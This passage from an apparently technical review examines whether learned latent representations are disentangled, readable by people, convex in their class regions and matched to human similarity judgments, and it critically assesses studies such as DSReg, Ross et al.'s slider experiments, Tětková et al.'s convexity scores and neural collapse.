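- **Temporal structure.** In a video where size changes slowly and brightness quickly, a mixed coordinate contains both speeds, and a learner can look for coordinates that contain only one.
- **Sparse mechanisms.** If each action or cause affects only a few factors, a code that mixes them makes the effects look more widespread than they are.

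A recent result of the sparse kind needs neither labels nor a decoder. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, start from a network that learns by predicting the code of the next observation from the code of the present one. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The world's state z consists of d independent factors with standard normal distributions. It changes from one moment to the next by z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh standard normal noise.
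2. The code also has d coordinates and a standard normal distribution, and training has brought the codes of successive moments as close together as possible.
3. No two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, such as pixels.
4. The effects of different factors on a variable never cancel in a fixed proportion across all states.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved earlier that, under the first two assumptions, the code is a rotation of the true factors, possibly with a reflection. Zheng and colleagues then choose the rotation for which the observed variables depend on the fewest coordinates in total. They prove that each coordinate of the resulting code equals one true factor, though its sign may be flipped and the factors may be in a different order.

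The squares show why counting dependencies works. Suppose the smallest square covers 16 pixels and the largest 100, with slightly blurred edges so that pixels change smoothly. Brightness affects all 100 pixels. Size affects only the 84 outside the smallest square, because the inner 16 are always covered. The tidy code therefore has 184 dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate affects all 100 pixels, for a total of 200. The distribution of codes is the same before and after the rotation, but the higher count shows that the factors have been mixed.

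The third assumption is weaker than those of earlier theorems based on sparse structure, because it allows one factor's set of pixels to lie entirely inside another's. It can still fail in ordinary scenes. For example, overall lighting and camera gain both affect every pixel, so this method cannot separate them if both vary. The first assumption is more restrictive, because it rules out correlated factors and categorical ones such as shape.

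In practice, Zheng and colleagues estimate the dependencies from neighbouring samples and minimise the sum of their sizes instead of counting them. On synthetic data, the MCC was 0.853 with 128 factors and 0.821 with 2,048. An unrotated random mixture of 2,048 factors would score only about 0.09, so the method recovers most of the structure even at this size. But with an average correlation of 0.82, up to a third of a typical coordinate's variance can still come from other factors. These tests also started from perfect rotations of the true factors, which skips the difficult step of learning such a code. With image encoders trained from scratch on small rendered scenes, the method matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. On a version of dSprites, the learned code was not quite a rotation of the factors, which limited recovery. All their benchmarks are simulated or rendered, and none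 uses a physical robot.

### Matching the score to the claim

Zheng and colleagues use R² to check whether the whole state is present and MCC to check whether each factor has its own coordinate. The table likewise matches each of the other common claims to a test.

| Claim | Suitable score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains the factors in linear form | R² on held-out samples | Enough samples; correlated factors are acceptable |
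| Each factor has its own coordinate | MCC, with R² to reveal missing factors | Independent factors, as many coordinates as factors, many samples |
| Each coordinate carries only one listed factor | DCI disentanglement, with informativeness | Factors not closely related, few surplus coordinates, at least 500 samples |
| No other coordinates jointly hide a copy of a factor | Knockout test | A predictor flexible enough to find the copy |

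If coordinates may bend their factors, the rank-correlation version of MCC is the better choice in the second row.

Correlated factors remain the hardest case, because R² does not test whether the axes match the factors, and MCC hardly distinguishes separate factors from mixed ones. Researchers who have only correlated data can at least mix their code and score it again. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the mixed code would score 0.98 and a perfect one 1, so a model's score of 0.98 would be little evidence that it had separated the factors.

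## Can people read disentangled dimensions?

A model can recover every factor in a dataset and still have axes that no one can understand. A disentanglement score compares each axis with a list of factors, but a reader has to connect the axis with a concept they already have. This is hard when a factor has no everyday name, such as the biological processes that ripen an apple, or when one concept covers several factors, as "ripe" covers colour, firmness and smell. People can also describe the same thing using different sets of factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that width and diagonal describe a rectangle as fully as length and width do.

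### Moving sliders to match a picture

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could understand latent coordinates by letting them control the coordinates. Participants saw two pictures decoded from randomly drawn codes. One was the target, and the other changed as they moved its sliders, one for each coordinate. They had to make the two pictures agree by at least 90%, but could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds. A participant who knows which slider controls size can adjust it without first experimenting with the others.

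The first experiments used dSprites and a new dataset called Sinelines, whose charts each add a sine wave to a straight line:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk tried three models with five sliders each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model with one slider for each true factor. The table compares their results with two disentanglement scores.

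| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

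Within each dataset, people solved more questions with models that had higher DCI scores. But the Sinelines and dSprites VAEs have the same score, and participants found the dSprites one much harder. A small pilot study in which participants thought aloud suggests why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height, which one participant quickly worked out. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, which confused the participant who used them. Even with a slider for every true factor, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions.

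Three models per dataset, with scores this far apart, cannot show whether a small difference in score matters to users. However, according to Sepliarskaia and colleagues, a qualitative study by Abdi and colleagues, *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (2019), reached conclusions inconsistent with the usual scores. Both findings can be true if the scores separate very good codes from very bad ones but rank the codes in between unreliably.

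### Why rows of pictures are a poor test

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, closer to the way papers usually present latent traversals. Participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. They could also see other pictures in which that coordinate varied, arranged in rows or sorted into three groups.

This task did not reliably distinguish the models. For Sinelines with grouped pictures, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The higher accuracy did not reflect a better understanding of the autoencoder. Pilot participants described matching pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did, and the autoencoder's "low" and "high" examples sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a shape turned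 by almost a full circle looks like one that has not been turned, so accuracy for rotation was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The layout also affected the answers. When a row of pictures ran from left to right, people struggled to notice a shape moving in the same direction, but they almost always noticed vertical movement. This layout can therefore make a clear axis look obscure. People can also answer questions about an obscure axis correctly without understanding it.

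### Handwritten digits and the names people gave

Photographs and handwriting usually come without a list of true factors, but people can still try to match a target. Ross and colleagues tested several models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 15 people per model and a lower threshold of 75% agreement. With five coordinates, people solved 38% of the questions with an ordinary autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with the β-TCVAE, Chen and colleagues' model with the extra penalty on total correlation. They solved 73% with a version of the β-TCVAE that also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for the digit.

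The experimenters kept only participants who solved at least one question. With ten coordinates, this left 42% of those who tried the autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the model trained with labels. The published averages for these models are 35% and 71%. Scoring the excluded participants as zero would lower these averages to about 15% and 62%, so the exclusions probably made the autoencoder look better than it was.

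Participants could solve some questions without understanding the sliders, by moving each one until the agreement figure stopped rising. This is easier when the model can draw only a narrow range of pictures. But it doesn't explain the main result. People did better with the model trained with labels than with the plain β-TCVAE, even though the model trained with labels reconstructed digits more accurately, which suggests that it can draw a wider range.

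Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, and could type a name beside each control. Five used the five-coordinate models. For the digit control, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". For one slider of the same model, most names referred to rotation or skew. For another, the names were "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". One student felt that some controls had a clear effect but that "there's not an agreed upon word for it". The digit control had the clearest name, and it was the only one that people had defined in advance, by labelling the digits. The sample is small, but it suggests that separating the coordinates helps people use them more than it helps people agree on what they mean.

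### Alignment with a particular person's concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a relation between a model's variables and a particular person's concepts. A doctor may need an explanation to use the word "intraepithelial", which would make no sense to a patient. The person's concepts can also differ from the factors that generated the data. Someone who is colour-blind may not see a difference in wavelength that affected the picture.

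Their definition of alignment comes from a thought experiment about naming. Suppose a person has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the model's coordinates while turning it. If they can tell which coordinate belongs to which knob, they can transfer the concept's name to the coordinate. In the simplest case, each concept can change without affecting the others. The code is then aligned if every coordinate zⱼ that is meant to be readable has the form

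zⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), nⱼ),

where h_π(j) is the concept assigned to coordinate j, nⱼ is independent noise, and every concept has at least one coordinate. There are two further conditions:

1. **No mixing.** While h_π(j) stays fixed, zⱼ does not change, whatever happens to the other factors.
2. **A steady direction.** As h_π(j) increases, the average value of zⱼ over the noise always rises or always falls.

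Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment adds the second, so it is strictly stronger.

For someone whose concepts are size s and brightness b, the tidy code (s, b) meets both conditions, and so does the stretched code (100s, b). The mixed code, with z₁ = s + b and z₂ = s − b, fails the first. A code fails only the second if z₂ = b and z₁ is s for squares of at least average size and s + 3 for smaller ones. Each coordinate still depends on one factor, and the mutual information gap is the same as for the tidy code. But as z₁ increases, the square grows from average to largest, then jumps to the smallest size and grows back towards average. A person varying z₁ would have trouble recognising that it represents size.

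The tidy code is not aligned for everyone, even with the same network and pictures. Suppose a photographer describes the pictures by size and total light. Enlarging a square while keeping the total light constant makes it dimmer, so changing only the photographer's size concept changes both coordinates. The second coordinate also changes with total light, so it mixes two of the photographer's concepts and fails the first condition.

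Many concepts do not fit on one axis, so Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks of related variables. For example, two coordinates may together represent an object's position, and they may mix with each other but not with coordinates in other blocks. The person must be able to predict how the block will change, and the map must be reversible. By this definition, the mixed code could be acceptable for someone who finds it easy to think about size and brightness together. People may not find this easy, since the diagonal sliders confused one participant, although those sliders also moved the shape along curved paths. Marconato and colleagues say that user studies are needed to find out which maps people can predict.

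They don't claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since people can be inattentive or overloaded with information. They also accept that approximate alignment may be enough, because people communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean.

### How much people's concepts differ

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured these differences for ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of the 1,799 participants got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most of their answers were not guesses.

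The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that keeps the number of groups small unless the answers fit more groups better. With samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same variant was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, they asked 1,000 people whether features applied, such as whether a finch is smart, and found 6 to 11 variants of each animal concept.

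Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averages 50% and ranges from 33% to 62%, which they interpret to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures cannot be simple percentages of matching answers. With two options, random pairs of people match about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often otherwise, so an average of 33% is impossible. The evidence from the groups does not depend on this measure of agreement.

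Different similarity judgments also don't show that people apply a word to different things. Two people could call the same birds finches and still disagree about whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. In the second experiment, most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but there was disagreement about whether seals are graceful. The concepts had a shared core, and people differed mostly in what they associated with it.

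This variation affects any test that scores a model against a single set of correct answers. If six out of ten people use "bright" for the brightness of a square's surface and four use it for the total light in the picture, a majority vote makes surface brightness the correct answer. An axis for total light then scores badly, although four people would read it easily, and a perfect score means only that an axis matches how the other six use the word. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the model against each person or group separately and reporting how well people agree.

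Researchers also need to measure agreement between people instead of estimating it. Participants typically expected about two-thirds of other people to share their answer, even when hardly anyone did. A researcher who finds the meaning of an axis obvious is likely to overestimate agreement too.

### Units that match neurons in the monkey brain

Some researchers have compared disentangled coordinates with neurons instead of people's descriptions. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-processing area of two macaques, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs, then predicted each neuron's activity from all of a model's latent coordinates. Their matching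 score is high when the prediction for each neuron depends mostly on a single coordinate, which is essentially DCI completeness with neurons in place of factors.

The β-VAEs scored higher than all eight alternatives, including an ordinary VAE, principal component analysis and a hand-built model of faces. They matched the neurons about as well as small subsets of the neurons matched the whole set. The score dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of them, even though the averages carry much the same information along different axes. This is good evidence that the β-VAE's axes are not arbitrary, since some neurons in a brain respond along similar ones.

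The match covers only part of what the neurons respond to. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single β-VAE coordinate that explained more than half of the variation the hand-built model explained with 50 coordinates. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* likewise notes that the dimensions such a model learns seem to miss fine details, such as the relative size and position of the eyes and nose.

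A coordinate can match a neuron closely and still be unreadable, because the matching score doesn't depend on whether anyone understands either one. For example, both could respond to the same combination of jaw width and skin tone, for which no one has a word.

Higgins and colleagues therefore tested readability separately. They asked 300 people to choose a label for each of 11 coordinates from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% agreed on a single label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement was 70.5% for the clearest coordinate and 10.9% for the least clear, which is no better than chance. These results only partly support Higgins and colleagues' conclusion that people can interpret the coordinates. Some are readable, but on average about two-thirds of people did not choose the most popular label, even though choosing from a list is easier than thinking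 of a word.

Some of that disagreement may come from the labels rather than the coordinates, since people can differ over what counts as an older face or a smile. Researchers could check this by asking the same people to label faces that differ in one known way, such as computer-generated faces that change only in age. If people agreed about those faces but not about the model's, the disagreement would come from the model's axis.

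## Do concepts form convex regions in trained networks?

A concept without its own axis can still occupy a well-defined region of a latent space. According to the theory of conceptual spaces, that region should be convex, so any point between two points that represent dogs should also represent a dog. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková et al., preprint 2023, *Nature Communications* 2025) tests this prediction on trained networks.

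They started with networks that had learned from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or a sentence. Such a network doesn't output category labels, so they froze it and trained a readout on its last layer. The readout scores each class, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and predicts the most probable class. They also studied fine-tuned versions, in which training on the labels had changed the network itself. In both cases, the region for "dog" consists of the latent vectors that the model labels "dog".

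### Scoring segments and paths

The Euclidean convexity score uses straight segments. For one layer and one class, the steps are:

1. Collect the layer's latent vectors for all inputs that the model assigns to the class.
2. Draw pairs of these vectors at random.
3. Compute ten equally spaced points on the segment between the two vectors in each pair.
4. Pass each point through the remaining layers and record the predicted label.
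5. Find the share of the ten points that get the class's label, then average over the pairs.

Suppose a layer records a square's area and brightness on positive scales, and the remaining layers label the square "faint" if area times brightness is at most 30. A small bright square at (1, 12) and a large dim one at (12, 1) are both faint, since each has a product of 12. Of the ten evenly spaced points between them, (2, 11), (3, 10), (10, 3) and (11, 2) are also faint, with products of 22 or 30. The other six have products from 36 to 42, so they are not faint. The pair therefore scores 0.4, the fraction of intermediate points labeled faint. If the layer recorded the logarithms of area and brightness instead, "faint" would fill a half-plane and every pair of faint squares would score 1.

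Most points on these segments don't correspond to any real input. The graph convexity score avoids them by moving only between vectors of actual inputs:

1. Treat the vector of every input, from all classes, as a node in a graph.
2. Join each node to its ten nearest neighbours, and give each link a length equal to the Euclidean distance.
3. Draw pairs of nodes from the same class and find the shortest path between them.
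4. Score each path by the share of its intermediate nodes that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
5. Average over the pairs.

If the shortest path between two dogs passes through a dog, a wolf and another dog, the pair scores 2/3. A directly linked pair scores 1 and an unconnected pair scores 0, so the average over these three pairs is 0.56. Tětková and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 20 neighbours, which made little difference.

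The two scores can differ for the same class. For example, 50 black swans and 50 white swans might form two tight clusters, far apart. If the later layers label everything above some flat boundary "swan", and both clusters lie above it, every segment between two swans stays in the region and the Euclidean score is 1. But each swan's ten nearest neighbours are all of its own colour. If no other animal links the clusters, pairs of different colours have no path and score 0. These are just over half of all pairs, so the graph score is about 0.5. For a crescent-shaped class, the graph score can be higher than the Euclidean score. Straight segments cross the hollow, where the label may change, while the shortest paths follow the curve and stay inside the class. In the preprint, the correlation between the two scores across classes was 0.57.

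### Results from five kinds of data

The preprint uses a different network for each of five kinds of data. The baseline in the table is the pretrained network's graph score when the inputs get random labels. The last column gives accuracy first with the network frozen, then after fine-tuning.

| Data | Network | Classes | Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 objects | 0.13% | 47% → 84% |
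| Wrist-sensor recordings | convolutional network | 4 activity levels | 25% | 72% → 77% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 9% | 64% → 99.9% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 20 discussion topics | 5% | 60% → 69% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 13% | 85% → 94% |

With C classes of similar size, the baseline is about 1/C, because each intermediate node has that chance of sharing the endpoints' label. All the real scores were well above it. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% in the fine-tuned one. The Euclidean score for the wrist-sensor data was already about 80% in the first layer the researchers measured. Fine-tuning generally raised both scores.

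Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because the baseline depends on the number of classes. The *Supplementary Materials* to the published article correct for this with

(score − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C),

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for perfect convexity. For blood cells, 78.4% becomes 0.75.

### Convexity that the readout guarantees

In the last layer, the Euclidean score was always 100%, as it had to be. Let z be a vector in that layer. The readout gives class k the score aₖ(z) = wₖ·z + cₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights and cₖ a constant. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

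pₖ(z) = exp(aₖ(z)) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(z)).

The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Now suppose the model assigns both x and y to class k. For any λ between 0 and 1 and any other class j,

aₖ(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λaₖ(x) + (1 − λ)aₖ(y) > λaⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)aⱼ(y) = aⱼ(λx + (1 − λ)y).

Class k therefore has the highest score at every point on the segment, so its region is convex. The proof places no condition on the weights, so it holds even for a readout with random weights or one trained on scrambled labels. This means we can't infer anything about what the network has learned from perfect Euclidean convexity in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues prove this theorem themselves and treat the 100% as expected.

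The theorem doesn't constrain the score in earlier layers, because later layers can fold the space so that a convex region at the end corresponds to a non-convex region, or several separate pieces, further back. If the later layers amount to an affine map, however, the region in the earlier layer is convex too. A high score in an early layer therefore suggests that the rest of the network does little folding between members of the same class, though the architecture could partly explain this. In a transformer, for example, each layer adds its result to its input, so the last few layers may change the vectors only slightly, which would keep the regions in the layers just before them close to convex. Scoring an untrained network with its own trained readout would show how much convexity exists before the layers themselves are trained.

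Tětková and colleagues also suggest that attention, the step in a transformer that combines information from different parts of the input, promotes convexity because it uses softmax. But attention uses softmax only to compute the weights for averaging vectors, and averaging doesn't by itself make the region for a class convex.

The graph score is more informative in the last layer, because the theorem doesn't fix its value. The pretrained network for blood cells scored 78.4% there, although its regions were perfectly convex in the Euclidean sense. The graph score also fell short of 100% for the wrist-sensor data, where the researchers suggest that some classes consist of several disconnected groups, like the two clusters of swans. This seems plausible for a class such as light physical activity, which covers many different movements.

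### Predicted labels and true labels

These results describe the regions that a model labels "dog", and the model's label can differ from the one people would give. This matters most for the pretrained image network. Its readout labelled only 47% of the validation images correctly, so more than half of them counted towards the wrong class's region.

True labels would test more directly whether human concepts are convex, but they don't fit the Euclidean score well. Nobody can assign a true label to a vector halfway between two photographs of dogs, so the points on the segment still need predicted labels. With true labels for the endpoints, the last-layer guarantee covers only pairs that the model classifies correctly. If every class had the average accuracy, both endpoints would be correct for about 22% of pairs (0.47²) before fine-tuning and about 70% (0.84²) after it. Any rise in the score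 would then partly reflect the rise in accuracy.

The graph score can use true labels throughout, since every node is a real input. Suppose the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, and its vector lies among the wolves. The shortest path from another dog to the husky would then pass through wolves and lower the score for "dog". With predicted labels, the husky counts as a wolf and doesn't lower that score. A score based on predicted labels therefore doesn't reflect the errors that make the model's category differ from the human one. Tětková and colleagues used true labels in earlier work and switched to predicted ones to study the model's decisions.

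### Does convexity predict later learning?

The study's most ambitious claim is that a class with a more convex region in the pretrained network is easier to learn later. The measure of learning is recall after fine-tuning, the share of a class's members that the model identifies correctly. Jensen (2025) states the claim strongly in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, saying that the more convex the regions, the better the model will learn the task.

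The preprint reports that recall has a correlation of 0.22 ± 0.06 with graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 with Euclidean convexity. The *Supplementary Materials* give 0.265 for graph convexity across the 1,000 image classes, averaged over all layers. With so many classes, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. It means that convexity accounts for about 7% of the variance in recall. If both quantities followed normal distributions, the more convex of two classes would have the higher recall about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

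The supplement also fits a straight line to the last-layer graph scores in each domain. The share of the differences in recall that this line explains varies widely:

| Data | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 69% |
| Images of blood cells | 18% |
| Text | 12% |
| Photographs | 7% |
| Speech | 1% |
| All domains together | 27% |

The 69% comes from only four classes. With four points, two unrelated variables would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six. The pooled 27% is also hard to interpret because it mixes domains whose convexity scores are not comparable. A domain with few classes and easy images may have high convexity and high recall for that reason alone. The photographs provide the best evidence because they have the most classes and their scores share one scale.

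Graph convexity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than intrinsic dimension, the number of parameters needed to describe a class's vectors. Three estimates of intrinsic dimension had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08 with that accuracy. But this comparison doesn't show that convexity helps learning. Zebras look alike and unlike other animals, so a network could easily put them in one compact region before fine-tuning and recognise them well afterwards, without one causing the other. A more demanding test would check whether convexity still predicts recall among classes that the frozen network already identifies equally well.

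The theory of conceptual spaces makes the narrower prediction that convex concepts can be learned from few examples. In this study, the text model was fine-tuned on about 500 posts per topic and the speech model on about 2,400 recordings per digit, so the correlations provide little evidence about learning from a handful of examples.

### Convex regions without a concept

The softmax theorem guarantees convex regions even when the labels are meaningless. If we give each photograph a random label from 1 to 10 and train a softmax readout on these labels, the region for "label 7" will be convex in the layer the readout uses, even though no one could say what the photographs in that region have in common.

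A meaningless class can also do well on the graph score. For example, an arbitrary straight line could divide points spread densely over a plane into two classes. Shortest paths through the points are nearly straight, so a path between two points on the same side will seldom cross the line, and the score will be far above the random-label baseline of 0.5. Random labels are scattered, so almost any grouping of nearby points beats them. Beating this baseline therefore shows only that members of a class tend to lie near one another. To show more, researchers could compare the score for "dog" with the scores for arbitrary regions of the same size, defined by readouts with random weights.

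One experiment in the *Supplementary Materials* suggests that graph convexity is somewhat related to human categories. The researchers took 5,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and grouped their latent vectors in 24 ways, using four clustering methods with different settings and no labels. Groupings with higher graph convexity tended to match the ImageNet classes better, with a correlation of 0.91 on one measure of agreement and 0.63 on another. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are, had correlations of 0.86 and 0.68 with the same two measures.

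Convexity thus seems useful for choosing among groupings, though about as useful as an older measure. The 24 groupings were variations on four methods, with 10, 50 or 100 clusters, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent trials. The result also applies only to whole groupings, so a single convex cluster could still contain photographs that no one would put together.

### Separable classes and manifold capacity

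Convexity is easy to confuse with linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary separates all members of one from all members of the other. For finite sets of points, such a boundary exists exactly when the sets' convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing each set) are disjoint.

Suppose four squares vary in size and brightness, both measured on a scale from −1 to 1. One class contains the large dim square at (1, −1) and the small bright one at (−1, 1). The other contains the large bright square at (1, 1) and the small dim one at (−1, −1). The convex hull of each class is a diagonal line segment that includes no member of the other class, so both classes would pass the kind of check that Douven used for bowls and vases. But the diagonals cross at (0, 0), so no straight line can separate the classes. A square at (0, 0) lies between the two members of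 each class but can have only one label, so at least one of the two regions isn't convex.

If the regions for two classes are convex and don't overlap, a flat boundary can always separate them. But finding such a boundary doesn't show that the regions are convex. For example, a linear probe may separate dogs from cats perfectly in a middle layer even though the network's own boundary between them is curved there.

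Separability is also a very weak condition when there are many dimensions. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) uses a classic result that a flat boundary can usually separate points with random labels as long as there are fewer than two points per dimension. Most of the networks in the convexity study have 768 dimensions, so the limit is 1,536 points. In these networks, a flat boundary would almost always separate 1,400 photographs split into two groups by coin toss.

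Cohen and colleagues therefore measured how many classes a layer can keep separable. They call the set of latent vectors for one object or class its manifold. Suppose a layer has N units and there are P manifolds. Assign each whole manifold at random to one of two groups, and check whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. When N and P are large, the answer changes abruptly from almost always yes to almost always no as P/N passes a critical value, the manifold capacity α. If each manifold consists of M points, then

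2/M ≤ α ≤ 2.

The lower limit applies if the points in a manifold have nothing in common, and the upper limit if they all coincide. With 768 dimensions and 50 images per class, a layer could separate about 31 classes if the images within each class were unrelated, and up to 1,536 if the images within each class all had the same vector.

In AlexNet and VGG-16, two early image classifiers, capacity rose from the level of random points in the pixels to about ten times that in the last layers. In AlexNet, the effective dimension of a manifold, roughly the number of directions in which it varies, fell from above 80 to about 20, and its radius relative to the distance between manifolds fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement, and classes of randomly shuffled images showed none. These controls give stronger evidence of learning than the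 random-label baseline for convexity because they also rule out the architecture as the main cause.

However, capacity can't show whether a class is convex. If a flat boundary has every point of a set on one side, the set's convex hull is on that side too. A class of dog images whose points form a hollow ring therefore has the same capacity as one whose points fill a disc of the same size, although only the disc is convex.

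A related way to measure the geometry is to test how well concepts can be learned from a few examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Their classifier averages five examples of each concept into a prototype, then assigns a new image to the nearer prototype, much as in Gärdenfors's account. A theory by Sorscher and colleagues predicts the classifier's errors from a few geometric properties. Errors are rarer when the centres of two concepts are farther apart relative to their spread, and when each concept varies in more directions.

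Across the visual cortex, the classifier improved mainly because the centres moved apart. In the early layers of image networks, it improved because the number of directions increased, and the networks resembled the brain only in the late layers. Most of these results come from a model that predicts brain activity, but the measured activity showed similar patterns. Different arrangements can therefore classify concepts equally well. More directions per concept improve learning from few examples but lower the manifold capacity, so the two theories differ on whether more directions are desirable.

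### Neural collapse

Long training on labels can produce an extreme form of the same tidiness. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. Across seven datasets and three architectures, they observed four changes in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

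1. The vectors of each class converge on their average, the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall centre, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The model's decision approaches a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

(The name resembles "model collapse", but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that the latter is an unrelated failure of generative models trained on their own output.)

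The last change gives the nearest-prototype rule from the theory of conceptual spaces, with Euclidean distance. The softmax readout made the regions convex before any collapse. Collapse adds a prototype for each region, since the class mean now lies at the region's centre.

Papyan and colleagues claimed that this geometry improves interpretability and performance on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that neural collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. They also note that a network could collapse perfectly on its training images and still classify new images at random. Their version of the conjecture covers every training set with at least two labels, which would include sets with scrambled labels. If the conjecture holds for those sets, even a meaningless class can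 have a prototype and a convex region.

In some of their experiments, the last-layer features of networks with more collapse worked worse for a new task. This complicates the claim that convexity helps later learning. As the members of each class converge on one point, the segments between them shrink and almost any test of convexity becomes easy to pass. But differences within a class, such as those between huskies and poodles in a "dog" class, also disappear, and a new task may need them.

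Full collapse would also make all pairs of classes equally similar. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, whether the pair is dog and wolf or dog and lorry. Perfectly convex classes can therefore retain no information about which things people find alike. However, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity was correlated with agreement with human judgments in the vision transformers it studied.

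## Do distances in latent space match the similarities people see?

Convexity does not determine where classes lie relative to one another. A network could represent dogs as a convex region that is closer to lorries than to wolves. To test whether distances in latent space match human judgments of similarity, researchers ask people which things seem alike and compare the answers with distances or angles between latent vectors. The predictions of the theory of conceptual spaces depend on this match.

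### Comparing vectors with judgments

The usual measure for vectors is cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|),

which depends on the scale of the axes, so a result describes a particular trained network and layer.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is high for animals and the second for green, rough surfaces. A photograph of a lizard has the vector (1, 3), a dog (3, 0) and a leaf (0, 3). The cosine similarities are

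- lizard and leaf: 9/(3√10) = 0.95
- lizard and dog: 3/(3√10) = 0.32
- dog and leaf: 0

Representational similarity analysis compares whole tables of similarity scores. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Researchers build two square matrices containing the similarity of every pair of items, one from the model's vectors and one from people's judgments. They take the entries above the diagonal in each matrix, since those below it are duplicates, and correlate the two lists. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, because human ratings and cosines have different scales. If people rate the lizard and dog as the most similar pair, the lizard and leaf as the next, and the dog and leaf as the least similar, then the model ranks two of the three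 pairs in the wrong place and the correlation is 0.5.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and, instead of giving a rating, picks the one least like the others. Researchers then find the pair with the highest similarity in the model's latent space and count the remaining picture as the model's choice. Here the lizard and the leaf are the closest pair, so the model's choice is the dog, whereas most people would surely pick the leaf. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which the model's choice matches the person's.

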